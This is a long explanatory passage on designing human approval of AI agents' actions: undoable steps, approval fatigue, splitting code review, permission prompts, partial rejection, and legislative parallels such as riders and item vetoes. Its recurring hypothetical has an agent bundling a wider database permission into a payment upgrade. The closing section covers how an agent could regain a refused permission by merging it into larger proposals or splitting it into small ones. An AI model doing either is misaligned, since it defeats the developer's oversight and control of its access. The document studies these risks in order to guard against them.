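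*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to AI agents' tool calls. In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The flight is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee and nobody can unsend the email. The system lets the agent make the reservations immediately but holds the email. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other reservations and discards the email. If everything succeeds, it sends the email.

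Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on 500 runs in which the agent should have abandoned the task without sending an email. A saga sent 400 emails because it acts only after something has gone wrong. Restarting from a saved checkpoint sent 200, and Atomix sent none. Two existing methods also sent none, once the researchers had set them up for email. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email in Atomix, it sent 300. The protection therefore depends on someone correctly identifying the irreversible steps beforehand.

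Holding back the final step doesn't work when there are two irreversible steps, because one may succeed and the other fail. Databases can solve this with *two-phase commit*, which Gray compares to a wedding. Each participant first promises to go through with the transaction, and the coordinator completes it only if they all do. Email servers and most online services don't support this. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that software on the agent's side can't make the two steps all-or-nothing. It can only retry the failed step, then stop and report what happened.

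An agent can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a good order. Suppose it finds that the shop charged some customers twice, and proposes to refund them and email them about it. If it sends the email first and the refund fails, the shop has made a false promise. If it pays the refund first and the email fails, the customers have their money and the shop can write to them later. The email depends on the refund but not the reverse, so the two actions don't form an atomic unit.

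The agent may not know whether a step succeeded. An error from an online service doesn't prove that the action failed (*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, 2026). If a refund request times out, trying again might pay the customer twice. The agent can reduce this risk by giving each request a unique key, which lets services that support such keys ignore duplicates.

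Compensating steps are actions too, and someone has to choose them. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system that saves each step's inputs and outputs and uses a dependency graph to order the compensating steps. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that this system relies on a language model to find the right compensating operation and its input values, and the model could invent either. A reviewer who approved a hotel booking hasn't necessarily approved whatever the agent later does to reverse it.

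*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) avoids some of this by requiring earlier decisions. Its design requires a stated compensating step for actions with outside effects. It also classifies each action as fully, partly or not compensable, and requires explicit authorization for those that are not. In the payment upgrade, the permission would be at best partly compensable, because the developer could revoke the agent's database access but not recover customer records the agent had already copied elsewhere.

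Few systems can undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified. Before approving an outside action, a developer should therefore ask how the agent would reverse it.

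## How many separate decisions a reviewer can make well

An agent can divide a proposal into the smallest parts that work and still overload the developer, because she has to read every request. A long series of small requests can cause *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In a large bundle, though, she can miss an unwanted change among many good ones.

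### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. An agent has N parts and presents them in k requests of equal size. Each request costs the reviewer a, mostly in time and interruption. She is also more likely to miss an unwanted part in a larger request, and the model sets the cost of this at b times the number of parts per request. The total cost is

a·k + b·N/k

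Adding requests raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, at k = √(bN/a). If N = 24, a = 1 and b = 6, the best number is √144 = 12 requests, with two parts in each.

| Requests | Parts in each | Cost of interruptions | Cost of missed parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1 | 144 | 145 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
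| 24 | 1 | 24 | 6 | 30 |

With these numbers, the total burden of a single bundle is six times that of the best arrangement, while asking about every part separately adds only a quarter. If each interruption added a burden of 6 instead of 1, the best number of requests would be about five, and both extremes would have a total burden of 150. A proposal with four times as many parts is best split into only twice as many requests, each containing twice as many parts.

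The model leaves out fatigue, since it assumes the twentieth request takes as much effort as the first. Adding a term of 0.1k<sup>2</sup> for fatigue would lower the best number from 12 to 8. The model also treats all parts alike, although a permission change deserves more attention than a reformatted file. It has no rule against splitting an atomic unit when that gives a better result.

### Experiments on splitting code changes

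*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people review code better when unrelated changes arrive separately. The participants were 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students, who first learned the code of a small Java game by adding three features to it. They then reviewed two changes: a new behavior for one of the game's enemies and a reorganization of code that all the enemies shared. Together the changes covered about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted defects. Half the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received a separate pull request for each change.

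| Measure | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found by the group | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds | 0.66 |
| Understanding of the changes' purpose | Similar | Similar | Above 0.05 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect. Only the difference in false alarms, where a reviewer reports a defect that isn't there, was statistically significant. That result could still be due to chance, because the researchers ran several tests and chose not to correct for the number of tests. Each group could have found 42 defects (three for each of its 14 members), so both groups missed more than half.

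Screen recordings showed that the people with two pull requests spent more effort looking at the surrounding code, which may explain why they raised fewer false alarms. They also took longer on average to find a second defect (388 seconds against 263), perhaps because they had to switch between pull requests, but this difference wasn't significant either.

Di Biase and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Tao and Kim (2015), in which students did better on review tasks, in about the same time, when the changes were separate. Both experiments suggest that modest splitting doesn't slow reviewers down, but their results differ on whether it improves reviews. Di Biase's experiment compared one request with two, so it provides little evidence about the effect of twenty. Its participants looked for mistakes instead of choosing which changes to keep, so it can't show whether splitting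 helps people refuse riders.

### How people review agents' code

Agents combine tasks more often than people do. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 567 pull requests that developers created with Claude Code in early 2025 to 567 human-written ones from the same projects. In a hand-classified sample, 39.9 percent of the agent's pull requests had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2 percent of the human ones.

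Much of this mixing is harmless. The most common combinations were tests with a new feature, a bug fix or a reorganization of the code, as when the payment upgrade combines new tests with the version bump and call edits. The 39.9 percent therefore doesn't measure how often agents add something unrelated. The agent also wrote much longer descriptions, with a median of 355 words against 56, which may help a reviewer find a particular part but gives her more to read.

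Project maintainers accepted 83.8 percent of the agent's pull requests and 91 percent of the human ones. Watanabe and colleagues list excessive size among the most common reasons for rejection, but it accounts for only three of the 92 rejections. Maintainers gave no reason for 59 of them. Size may have mattered in some of those too, but the study is weak evidence that reviewers reject agents' work for being too large.

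For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Almost half of those who answered a question about size said the changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time. Sixty percent said this happened more often than before people wrote code with AI, and 13 percent said less often. Fifty-six percent agreed that reviewing left them more mentally drained than before, and 24 percent disagreed.

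The survey also asked which remedies helped most. Twenty-seven percent of respondents put checks by the author before submission in their top two, and 26 percent chose more information about the author's intent. Only 11 percent chose blocking pull requests above a certain size, but just 18 percent had used that remedy or seen it used. Newman and colleagues collected these opinions but didn't test whether any remedy improved reviews.

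Reviewers at one software company commented on a smaller share of changes as their workload grew. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, used company records to follow 802 developers there after its technology chief set a goal of doubling output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level by April 2026, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests each month as before, but approved twice as many without comment.

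The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, although they warn that the reversal rate misses many kinds of defect. It would also miss most riders. If the developer approved the payment upgrade without noticing the wider database access, the upgrade would still work and nobody would have a reason to reverse it.

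Public projects show even less human review, but the low rate isn't specific to agent-written changes. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61 percent and signs of human participation in only 16 percent. In projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, however, people visibly took part in reviewing 30 percent of the ag

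-written ones and 31 percent of the human-written ones. These figures understate how much people review, because a maintainer may read a change carefully and leave no comment.

### Approving one action at a time

Reviewing individual tool calls produces many more approval requests than reviewing pull requests does. Wang and colleagues say that asking Claude Code to reorganize a website's login code can trigger dozens of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, was 93 percent.

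Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If 97 percent of an agent's commands are safe and useful, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of them. A better test of reviewers is how many commands they block when the commands are known to be dangerous. According to a summary by Hyrax, Anthropic's testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier in auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent. The testers blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

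That decline is consistent with approval fatigue. But the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when fresh, so asking for approval less often would solve only part of the problem. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product that did better.

Another likely cause is that many prompts don't tell people what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A prompt to approve one call can therefore leave out as much as a prompt to approve a large bundle. These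 reports all involve damage, so they can't show how often such approvals turn out well.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers and found that even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to do this, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. Teaching developers about the risks may therefore do little by itself.

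Many users eventually stop reviewing each action. Resilient Cyber reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent by their 750th session. Anthropic attributes the change to growing trust. But practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure, so habit and fatigue may explain some of it. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

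Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, so they haven't simply stopped paying attention. Interrupting works for file edits but not for an email or a payment, because a developer may notice the mistake only after the agent has sent the email or made the payment.

### When to stop and check

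An agent can ask the user to check its work at a few chosen points, instead of after every step or only at the end. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. Seven were dissatisfied with checking only at the end. When the result looked wrong, most of them went back through the agent's steps from the beginning, found the first mistake, explained how to fix it and waited for the agent to redo the rest.

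The researchers turned this pattern into a model of how long a task takes. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the agent will next ask her to check at step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = C + P·V(j) + Σ Q<sub>m</sub>·[D<sub>m</sub> + R<sub>m</sub> + V(m − 1)]

C is the time she needs for the check, and P is the chance that every step since i is correct. V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from step j. The sum covers each step m where the first mistake could have happened, and Q<sub>m</sub> is the chance that it happened there. In that case she spends D<sub>m</sub> finding the mistake and the agent spends R<sub>m</sub> redoing the work from that step, after which they continue from the last correct step. The formula leaves out the time she takes to explain the fix because it is the same no matter when she finds the mistake. A program works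 backwards from the final step and chooses the checks that minimize the total expected time.

This model is more flexible than the one with a·k and b·N/k because checks don't have to be evenly spaced. Under it, checks are more frequent where the agent is unreliable or where redoing the work would take a long time.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university. A simulated agent filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each participant did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a check only at the end. The agent made its mistake at the same point both times. Participants also did one task without a mistake, so that they wouldn't always expect one.

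The extra checks reduced the average time by 13.5 percent, from 265 to 229 seconds. The reduction was 17 percent for shopping, 16 percent for the game and 7 percent for image editing. Most of it came from the agent repeating less work. Each check also took 38 percent less time, because people had fewer steps to think about.

Checking along the way saved about 29 percent when the mistake came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it came late. Even so, 39 of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks, and seven preferred to check only at the end.

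The participants didn't try checking after every step, because the researchers compared that approach only in simulations. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short to show how people would respond to checks throughout a working day. Six of each person's seven tasks contained a mistake, whereas the accuracy rates in the model imply mistakes in about two thirds of tasks. More accurate agents would need fewer checks, so the time saved would probably be smaller.

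The model also includes only time and mistakes. In the payment upgrade, the agent can widen its own database access correctly every time, so a schedule based on accuracy would not include a check at that step. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems should require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

### Asking less often without hiding parts

Suppose the payment upgrade takes 24 tool calls. One changes the library version, nine edit the shop's code, six add tests, six reformat files, one lengthens the retry timeout and one widens the database access. The table compares ways to ask the developer about them.

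| Method | Interruptions | Separate choices | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every call | 24 | 24 | She may be approving automatically when the permission appears |
| Ask only about access changes | 1 | 1 | The longer timeout takes effect without review |
| Ask about the plan | 1 | 1 | The plan may describe the permission vaguely |
| Ask once for each decision | 5 | 5 | The agent has to group the calls correctly |
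| Show one batch with five choices | 1 | 5 | She may approve all five without reading them |

The second method divides actions into tiers, so that an agent takes low-risk, reversible actions freely and asks about the rest. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes research systems in which users set reusable rules for whether the agent may take an action, must ask the user first or may not take it, depending on the action's consequences. A sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from everything else, also lets the agent work without asking. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

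Tiers work well only if actions are classified correctly. The longer timeout is easy to reverse, but it may give customers a bad experience before anyone notices the problem. People's sense of risk can also mislead them. Many participants in the confirmation study thought that filling a shopping cart was too simple to need frequent checks, although the agent often failed at it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action, which would at least give the user a better basis for deciding.

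Wang and colleagues found no screening that adapts to risk in any of the 21 products they examined in April 2026, but Claude Code's auto mode now does something similar by default. Anthropic compared its classifier with people in a test with dangerous commands, but the test didn't show whether people make better decisions about the few requests that still reach them.

Approving a plan takes one decision, and Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual prompts. The comparison is misleading because a plan covers many actions. If users refused each of 16 prompts with an independent probability of 3 percent, they would refuse at least one prompt in 39 percent of tasks. Users may also reject a plan simply to ask for a better one. Hyrax's figures are observational and don't come from an experiment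 that compared plans with prompts.

An agent may have to change its plan when it learns something new. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission for one way of reaching a goal doesn't necessarily cover another. They describe MiniScope, a research system that selects the permissions a proposed plan needs. With these limits, a developer who approved a plan to upgrade a library would not also approve whatever the agent later decided to do with a database.

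Asking once for each decision lets a single approval cover the version change and the nine code edits, which must be applied together or not at all. The same method would suit an agent that refunds forty customers for the same mistake. The developer could approve a list of names and amounts, and the approval would cover only those refunds and then expire. Such an approval is much narrower than permission to issue any refund for the rest of the session.

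Software has to enforce that limit. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP that ties each approval to a standard description of the operation. It also keeps the credentials away from the agent, as Bindschaedler and colleagues proposed for merging code. These technical safeguards don't show that people understand the descriptions they approve.

A batch with separate choices interrupts the developer once and still lets her refuse the permission. It also puts the permission next to the reformatting, which may make it easier to see that the permission matters more. The experiments on splitting code are the closest evidence from people, but they compared separate pull requests, not separate choices on one screen. A direct test would be to hide an unwanted permission in both a batch and a series of prompts, then count how many people refused it and kept the upgrade.

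## Rejecting one part and keeping the rest

If the developer accepts the upgrade and refuses the permission, the agent has to build a combination that it never proposed and may never have tested. It can remove the refused part and everything that depends on it, check what remains, show her the result, and then run exactly what she approves.

If the developer rejects Y, the agent traces the dependency graph backwards from Y and removes Y and every part that needs it, directly or indirectly. The remainder is the largest set that can work without Y, because none of the removed parts can work without it. This result is only as reliable as the graph, so the agent still has to check the remainder.

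The agent should also collect all her answers before acting on any of them. If it installed the new library as soon as she accepted V, and she then refused C, the checkout would stop working.

### Refusing the permission, then the upgrade

In the graph, no other part needs P, so rejecting it removes nothing else. The agent prepares a copy of the code with V, C, T, R and F and runs the tests. Suppose one of the new tests fails because it needs the wider database access to read real payment records. This means that T needed P and the graph was missing an arrow. The agent can drop that test or rewrite it to use invented records. A rewritten test is a new part, so the developer has to see it before she approves the result.

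Suppose she then learns that the new version no longer accepts a card type that many of her customers use, so she refuses V as well. C needs V, and T needs both, so refusing V also removes C and T. R and F don't need V, but her earlier answers about them may no longer apply.

The agent ran the formatting tool after it edited the calls, so some of the changes in F apply to lines that no longer exist. The agent has to format the old code instead, which produces text she hasn't seen. R would run without trouble, but if she accepted the longer timeout only because the new library is slower, the agent shouldn't assume she still approves of it.

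Tests can't detect that problem, and they may miss others. When Lin and colleagues removed one of GPT-5.4's commits from a finished change, 4.3 percent of the relevant tests failed on average. Removing the entire change made only 9.4 percent fail. Because most of the tests pass without any of the new work, passing them is weak evidence that the remainder does what the reviewer wanted.

The simplest safeguard is to show her the remaining parts as a single proposal and ask her to confirm it, which requires one more decision. This adds little when she refuses P and every check passes, because the result is already clear from her separate answers. It is much more useful after she refuses V, when one remaining part has changed and another may no longer be needed.

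### Which parts can stand alone

Parliamentary procedure has a similar rule for dividing a proposal before a vote. Under *Robert's Rules of Order*, a widely used manual for running meetings, an assembly can vote to divide a motion if each part is "capable of standing as a complete proposition if the others are removed" (quoted in Gilbert). Mason's, the manual most state legislatures use, has a similar provision.

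Under this rule, the developer could ask for separate decisions on R, F and P, but not on V and C. The new tests (T) would also have to stay with V and C, because they make no sense without the upgrade. She therefore couldn't reject the tests and keep the upgrade, even though the upgrade works without them. For software, a better rule would let a reviewer reject any part whose removal leaves the rest working, even if that part couldn't work by itself.

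Gilbert also suggests using the rule to gather evidence about whether a bill contains a rider. If legislators vote unanimously not to divide the bill, it probably doesn't, since at least some of the rider's opponents would have voted to divide. A split vote is much weaker evidence that there is a rider, because opponents of a popular bill might ask for a division just to cast doubt on it. A developer who sees five separate choices and clicks "accept all" has also declined to divide the proposal, but this is weak evidence that she approves of every part if she has been clicking through prompts all day.

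### When separate answers produce a result nobody wants

A developer who sees all the parts together and decides on each one herself can choose any working combination. The risk of ending up with an unwanted combination is greater when different people decide on different parts. Suppose a payments lead decides on V, C and T, and a product manager decides on R. The manager accepts the longer timeout because she expects a slower library, but the payments lead refuses the upgrade. The shop ends up with the old library and the longer timeout, a combination neither of them wanted.

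Group votes can go wrong in the same way. Suppose three team leads vote on whether to add a chat box, a currency converter and a delivery map to the checkout page. Each lead likes a different pair, and they all know the page would be too slow with all three features.

| Outcome | Lead 1 | Lead 2 | Lead 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any one addition | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Chat and converter | +4 | +2 | +2 |
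| Chat and map | +2 | +4 | +2 |
| Converter and map | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| All three | −5 | −5 | −5 |

If each lead votes for her favorite pair, every addition passes 2 to 1. The page gets all three, which is the worst outcome for everyone. In a single vote, the whole bundle would have failed 3 to 0. The textbook chapter *Trouble in Direct Democracy* has a similar example, in which three roommates vote separately for a grill, a foosball table and faster internet, although each privately believes they can't afford all three.

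*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) describes this pattern. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and the winning combination can be the one the fewest people voted for. Here, none of the three leads voted for all three additions.

Brams and colleagues show that voting on each question separately is equivalent to scoring combinations of answers. With three questions, a combination gets +3 points from each ballot it matches on all three, +1 if it matches on two, −1 if it matches on one and −3 if it matches on none. The combination with the most points wins. In the checkout example, having all three additions matches every lead's ballot on two questions, so it gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 points. Having only the chat box and converter matches Lead 1's ballot completely but each of the other ballots on only one question, so it gets 3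 − 1 − 1 = 1 point. A combination that matches a lead's ballot on two questions gets +1 from that ballot even if the mismatch on the third makes the whole combination unacceptable to that lead, because separate votes can't record that.

Brams and colleagues found a real case in about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County in 1990, when voters decided on 28 statewide propositions. Nobody had voted for the combination that won in the county. This is less surprising given that 28 yes-or-no questions allow about 268 million combinations, far more than there were voters.

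Three environmental bond issues on the same ballot are better evidence. County voters approved two and rejected one, but fewer than 6 percent had voted for that combination, the fifth most common of the eight possible. Twenty-six percent had voted for all three and 25 percent against all three. Similarly, the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993, although only 18 percent of members voted for both.

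A ballot records only the combination a voter chose, so these figures don't show that most people disliked the results. Someone who wanted all three bonds may have been quite happy with two. The paradox can occur even when everyone's preferences are separable. It becomes harmful when getting most of what one wants is worse than getting none of it, as with the checkout page.

Such preferences aren't unusual. *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, gives the example of a voter who wants longer prison sentences and new prisons. If she can't have both, she would rather have neither, because longer sentences alone would make prison crowding worse. With two propositions, there are 24 ways to rank the four possible outcomes without ties, and 8 of them let a voter decide on each proposition without knowing the result of the other. With three propositions,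 only 384 of 40,320 rankings do. These figures don't show how common each ranking is among real voters, most of whom may well have preferences that let them decide on each proposition separately.

Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, reach the same conclusion about simultaneous votes. When some voters have nonseparable preferences, the result can be worse for everyone than every other possible outcome. They find that voting on the issues one after another or trading votes prevents this, and that legislatures make both easier than referendums do.

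Voting on the additions one after another would help the three leads. If each supports an addition whenever it improves on what they have already accepted, they would approve the chat box and then the converter, and all three would reject the map. But if the map came first and the chat box last, they would reject the chat box. Whoever sets the order decides which addition fails, so a team that lets an agent set it gives the agent some control over the result.

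Brams and colleagues prefer voting on whole combinations, for example by letting people approve every combination they find acceptable. They think this is practical for two or three related questions, which have four or eight combinations. The payment upgrade has 24 working combinations, too many for a ballot. The agent would have to select a few, which again gives it influence over the result. A final yes-or-no vote on the assembled set is simpler. It wouldn't find the best combination, but it would have stopped the overloaded checkout page.

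### Vetoes that create something new

Many American states let the governor strike individual items from spending bills, a power called an *item veto*. This power would have helped the governor of Pennsylvania who had to reject an entire improvement bill. But someone who can only delete text may still be able to create a new proposal by choosing what to remove.

In 1996, Congress gave the president a similar power to sign a bill and then cancel certain spending items and tax benefits in it. President Clinton canceled a provision that spared New York from possibly having to repay Medicaid money, and a tax break for people who sold food-processing plants to farmers' cooperatives. In Clinton v. City of New York (1998), the US Supreme Court held 6–3 that the 1996 law was unconstitutional. The Constitution allows a president to sign a bill or return it to Congress, and the majority held that canceling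 parts afterwards amounted to the president changing the law alone. Each cancellation left a shortened act that Congress had never passed. Justice Scalia, who dissented on this point, saw little difference between canceling an item and the old practice of letting presidents decide whether to spend money that Congress had made available.

Those cancellations removed whole provisions, but Wisconsin's governor can delete much smaller pieces. The State Democracy Research Initiative's *LeMieux v. Evers* describes the state's partial veto as an innovation meant to combat logrolling and restrain spending, and says governors have since used it to rewrite provisions completely. Newsday reported that Wisconsin is the only state where governors can strike individual words, numbers and punctuation from spending bills. According to a Wisconsin Legislature summary (2025), the governor may delete whole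 words and single digits, but not single letters within a word.

The best-known recent example concerned the limit on how much school districts may raise per pupil. In 2023, Governor Tony Evers proposed increases of $350 and $650 over two years, followed by increases tied to inflation. The legislature instead passed an increase of $325 a year for two years, with no inflation adjustment afterwards. Evers then deleted words, digits and punctuation from the legislature's text. Deleting the first two digits and the dash from "2024–25" left "2425", which extended the yearly increase to 402 years. If no later legislature changed the law, the limit would rise by a total of $130,650 per pupil instead of $650.

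The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld this 4–3 in *LeMieux v. Evers* (2025). Under its earlier decisions, the text left after a partial veto must be a "complete, entire, and workable law" related to the original bill. Stafford Rosenbaum's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Governor’s “400-Year Veto” and Affirms Expansive Partial-Veto Power* explains that the new text met these requirements because it was workable and still dealt with school funding. The court also found nothing in the state constitution that prevented a governor from making new numbers by striking digits.

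The power applies only to bills that include an appropriation, and two months later the same court unanimously held that Evers had exceeded it by partially vetoing a literacy bill, according to Spears (2025), in *Wisconsin Supreme Court strikes down Gov. Tony Evers’ partial veto*. In November 2026, Wisconsin voted on an amendment to prohibit partial vetoes that create or increase taxes or fees. Early reports of the result conflicted. Goldstein (2026), in *Two Republican constitutional amendments pass, one fails. Here’s what that means*, reported that the amendment had passed, while WVBO-FM's *2/3 State Referendums fail on the November 3 Wisconsin ballot* (2026) reported a narrow defeat with 98 percent of the vote counted.

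After a partial refusal, an agent might check whether the remaining code works and whether it still concerns the original task. Wisconsin's two tests closely resemble these checks, and the 402-year increase passed both. Deletion can change the meaning of software just as easily. If a line of the shop's settings reads "do not retry declined cards", a reviewer who strikes "not" leaves a valid instruction to do the opposite.

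A developer with full authority over the code may make that change, so the constitutional objection doesn't apply to her. But neither the agent nor any other reviewer has considered the new version. If a security engineer approved the original line, his approval shouldn't cover the edited one. A button labeled "reject" should therefore remove a whole part, and the agent should treat anything smaller as an edit that produces a new proposal.

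### Removing one side of a compromise

*Severability* is the question of whether the rest of a law can stay in force after a court removes one part. Courts generally ask whether the remaining provisions can still operate, and whether the legislature would have passed them without the missing one. The second question is difficult for a court because the legislature has usually changed since it passed the law, but an agent can ask the developer whether they still want the remaining actions after rejecting one.

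Gilbert warns that severance can "pervert the deal" when a bill results from a trade. In the earlier logroll example, Reviewer 1 accepted part B to get part A, and Reviewer 2 accepted A to get B. If a court removes B after both have voted for the bundle, Reviewer 1 keeps her gain of 3, while Reviewer 2 loses 1 and gets nothing in return. If the court instead strikes down both parts, both reviewers return to 0 and can negotiate again, though they have lost time.

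One reply is that Reviewer 2 can propose B again. According to a brief from the Wisconsin Legislature (2025), the majority in the Wisconsin case made a similar point by listing what legislators could do about a veto they disliked, including passing a new bill, amending the constitution with voters' approval, and keeping policy out of spending bills. But proposing something again works poorly for someone who has already given up her side of a bargain. Reviewer 1 now has A and no reason to vote for B. In Wisconsin, a new bill would go to the same governor, who could veto it.

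The reply is much stronger when the parties are a developer and an agent. The agent gave up nothing to get its proposal approved, so refusing P doesn't cheat it, and it can prepare another version within minutes. If it has a good reason to need database access, it can separately request access to specific records for a set time.

Rejecting one part of a proposal can still undo a technical compromise between parts. Suppose the agent had paired the longer retry timeout with a limit of three attempts, to reduce the risk of charging a customer twice. The timeout would run without the limit, so the dependency graph might show no arrow between them. A developer who rejected the limit as unnecessary code would keep the longer timeout without the safeguard against double charges. The agent should tell her when one part exists to make another safer, and ask again about the timeout if she rejects the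 limit.

### Tying the approval to what will run

All of this work is wasted if the agent then runs something other than the version the developer approved. European rules for online payments guard against a similar problem by requiring the code a customer enters to be linked to the amount and the recipient, so that changing either one makes the code invalid.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies this idea to agents' tool calls. In its design, the agent sends each call to a gateway, a separate program on a computer that the agent can't control. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form that lists its complete effect, such as every recipient of an email. The gateway then writes the approval request from that list and puts the agent's own explanation in a box marked as untrusted. It also computes a *digest*, a short code that changes if anything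 in the list changes. When the user approves, the user's phone signs the digest, and the gateway runs only the stored call. Each approval expires after a set time and works only once.

Kodathala and colleagues tested the approval request on 15 language models acting as reviewers. The models caught 30 percent of harmful requests when they saw the agent's description and 98 percent when they saw the gateway's. They also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. The phone added no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation screen on the agent's own computer. No people took part, so the results can't show how much the clearer request would help a tired developer.

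The design covers single calls, but the same method would work for what remains after a partial refusal. After the developer refused P, the software would compute a digest of the finished code with V, C, T, R and F, and her approval would apply only to that digest. If the agent later rewrote a test or reformatted another file, the digest would change and the agent would have to ask again.

Strict binding can therefore produce many more requests, some about trivial changes. Kodathala and colleagues let the user approve a stated range for a particular value in advance. This approval covers a fixed number of uses and expires at a fixed time, and every other value must still match exactly.

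Kodathala and colleagues also point out that an approval step can't stop anything that the existing rules allow. If the agent's account could read some customer records before the upgrade, it can still read them after the developer refuses P. To change that, she has to reduce the account's current access herself.

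## Evading the limits by merging or by splitting

After a developer refuses the database permission, the agent could still get the same access by including it in a later, larger proposal (merging) or by asking for it a little at a time (splitting). Limits on bundling can encourage splitting, because a shop that insists on small proposals will receive many of them, and each will look minor. Legislatures have mostly had trouble with merging, while banking, environmental and tax law have had to deal with splitting.

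### Broad titles and placeholder bills

The simplest way to keep unrelated parts together is to give the proposal a broad title, since almost any parts share a subject at some level of abstraction. In the British Parliament, a bill's full title limits what the bill can contain, so drafters often add "and for connected purposes". A budget's subject is also broad enough to hold unrelated parts together. In 2005, Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down the entire national budget law because almost half of its paragraphs had nothing to do with public finances. Those paragraphs changed 44 other laws, including ones on health and education.

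A narrow title makes an addition easier to challenge. In 2005, West Virginia's legislature passed a bill on how many members cities could appoint to their parks boards. Someone had added a provision that made English the state's official language, and most legislators noticed it only after they had passed the bill. Governor Joe Manchin supported the provision but vetoed the bill because it broke the state's single-subject rule. The provision might have survived in a bill on "state and local government", but nobody could plausibly call it part of the rules for parks boards.

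A *placeholder bill* has little or no content when a legislator introduces it. It meets the deadline for new bills, and the sponsor adds the real proposal later by amendment. In a related method, one chamber passes an ordinary bill, then the other replaces its contents with those of a different bill and passes the result, typically within a day. The first chamber can then agree to the changes without holding hearings on them. Kansas lawmakers passed nearly a quarter of one year's laws this way, and California lawmakers used it in 2025 for a redistricting measure. Supporters say the method saves time.

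When legislators replace a bill's contents late in the process, the final vote enacts a text that the hearings didn't cover. A single-subject rule does little to prevent this, because the finished bill may well have only one subject. Oregon has such a rule, and the new contents must stay within the subject of the placeholder bill, which gives sponsors a reason to choose a broad subject.

An agent's plan can contain a placeholder too. If the developer approves a step called "run post-upgrade tasks" before the agent has written the tasks, she has approved only a title. A digest of the exact contents would prevent a later substitution, but it can't cover contents that don't exist yet. Once the agent has written the tasks, it should bring the step back for approval, and she should review it as a new proposal. If she reviews it as an update to a plan she has already accepted, she will be in the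 position of the first chamber, looking only at amendments.

### False and avoidable dependencies

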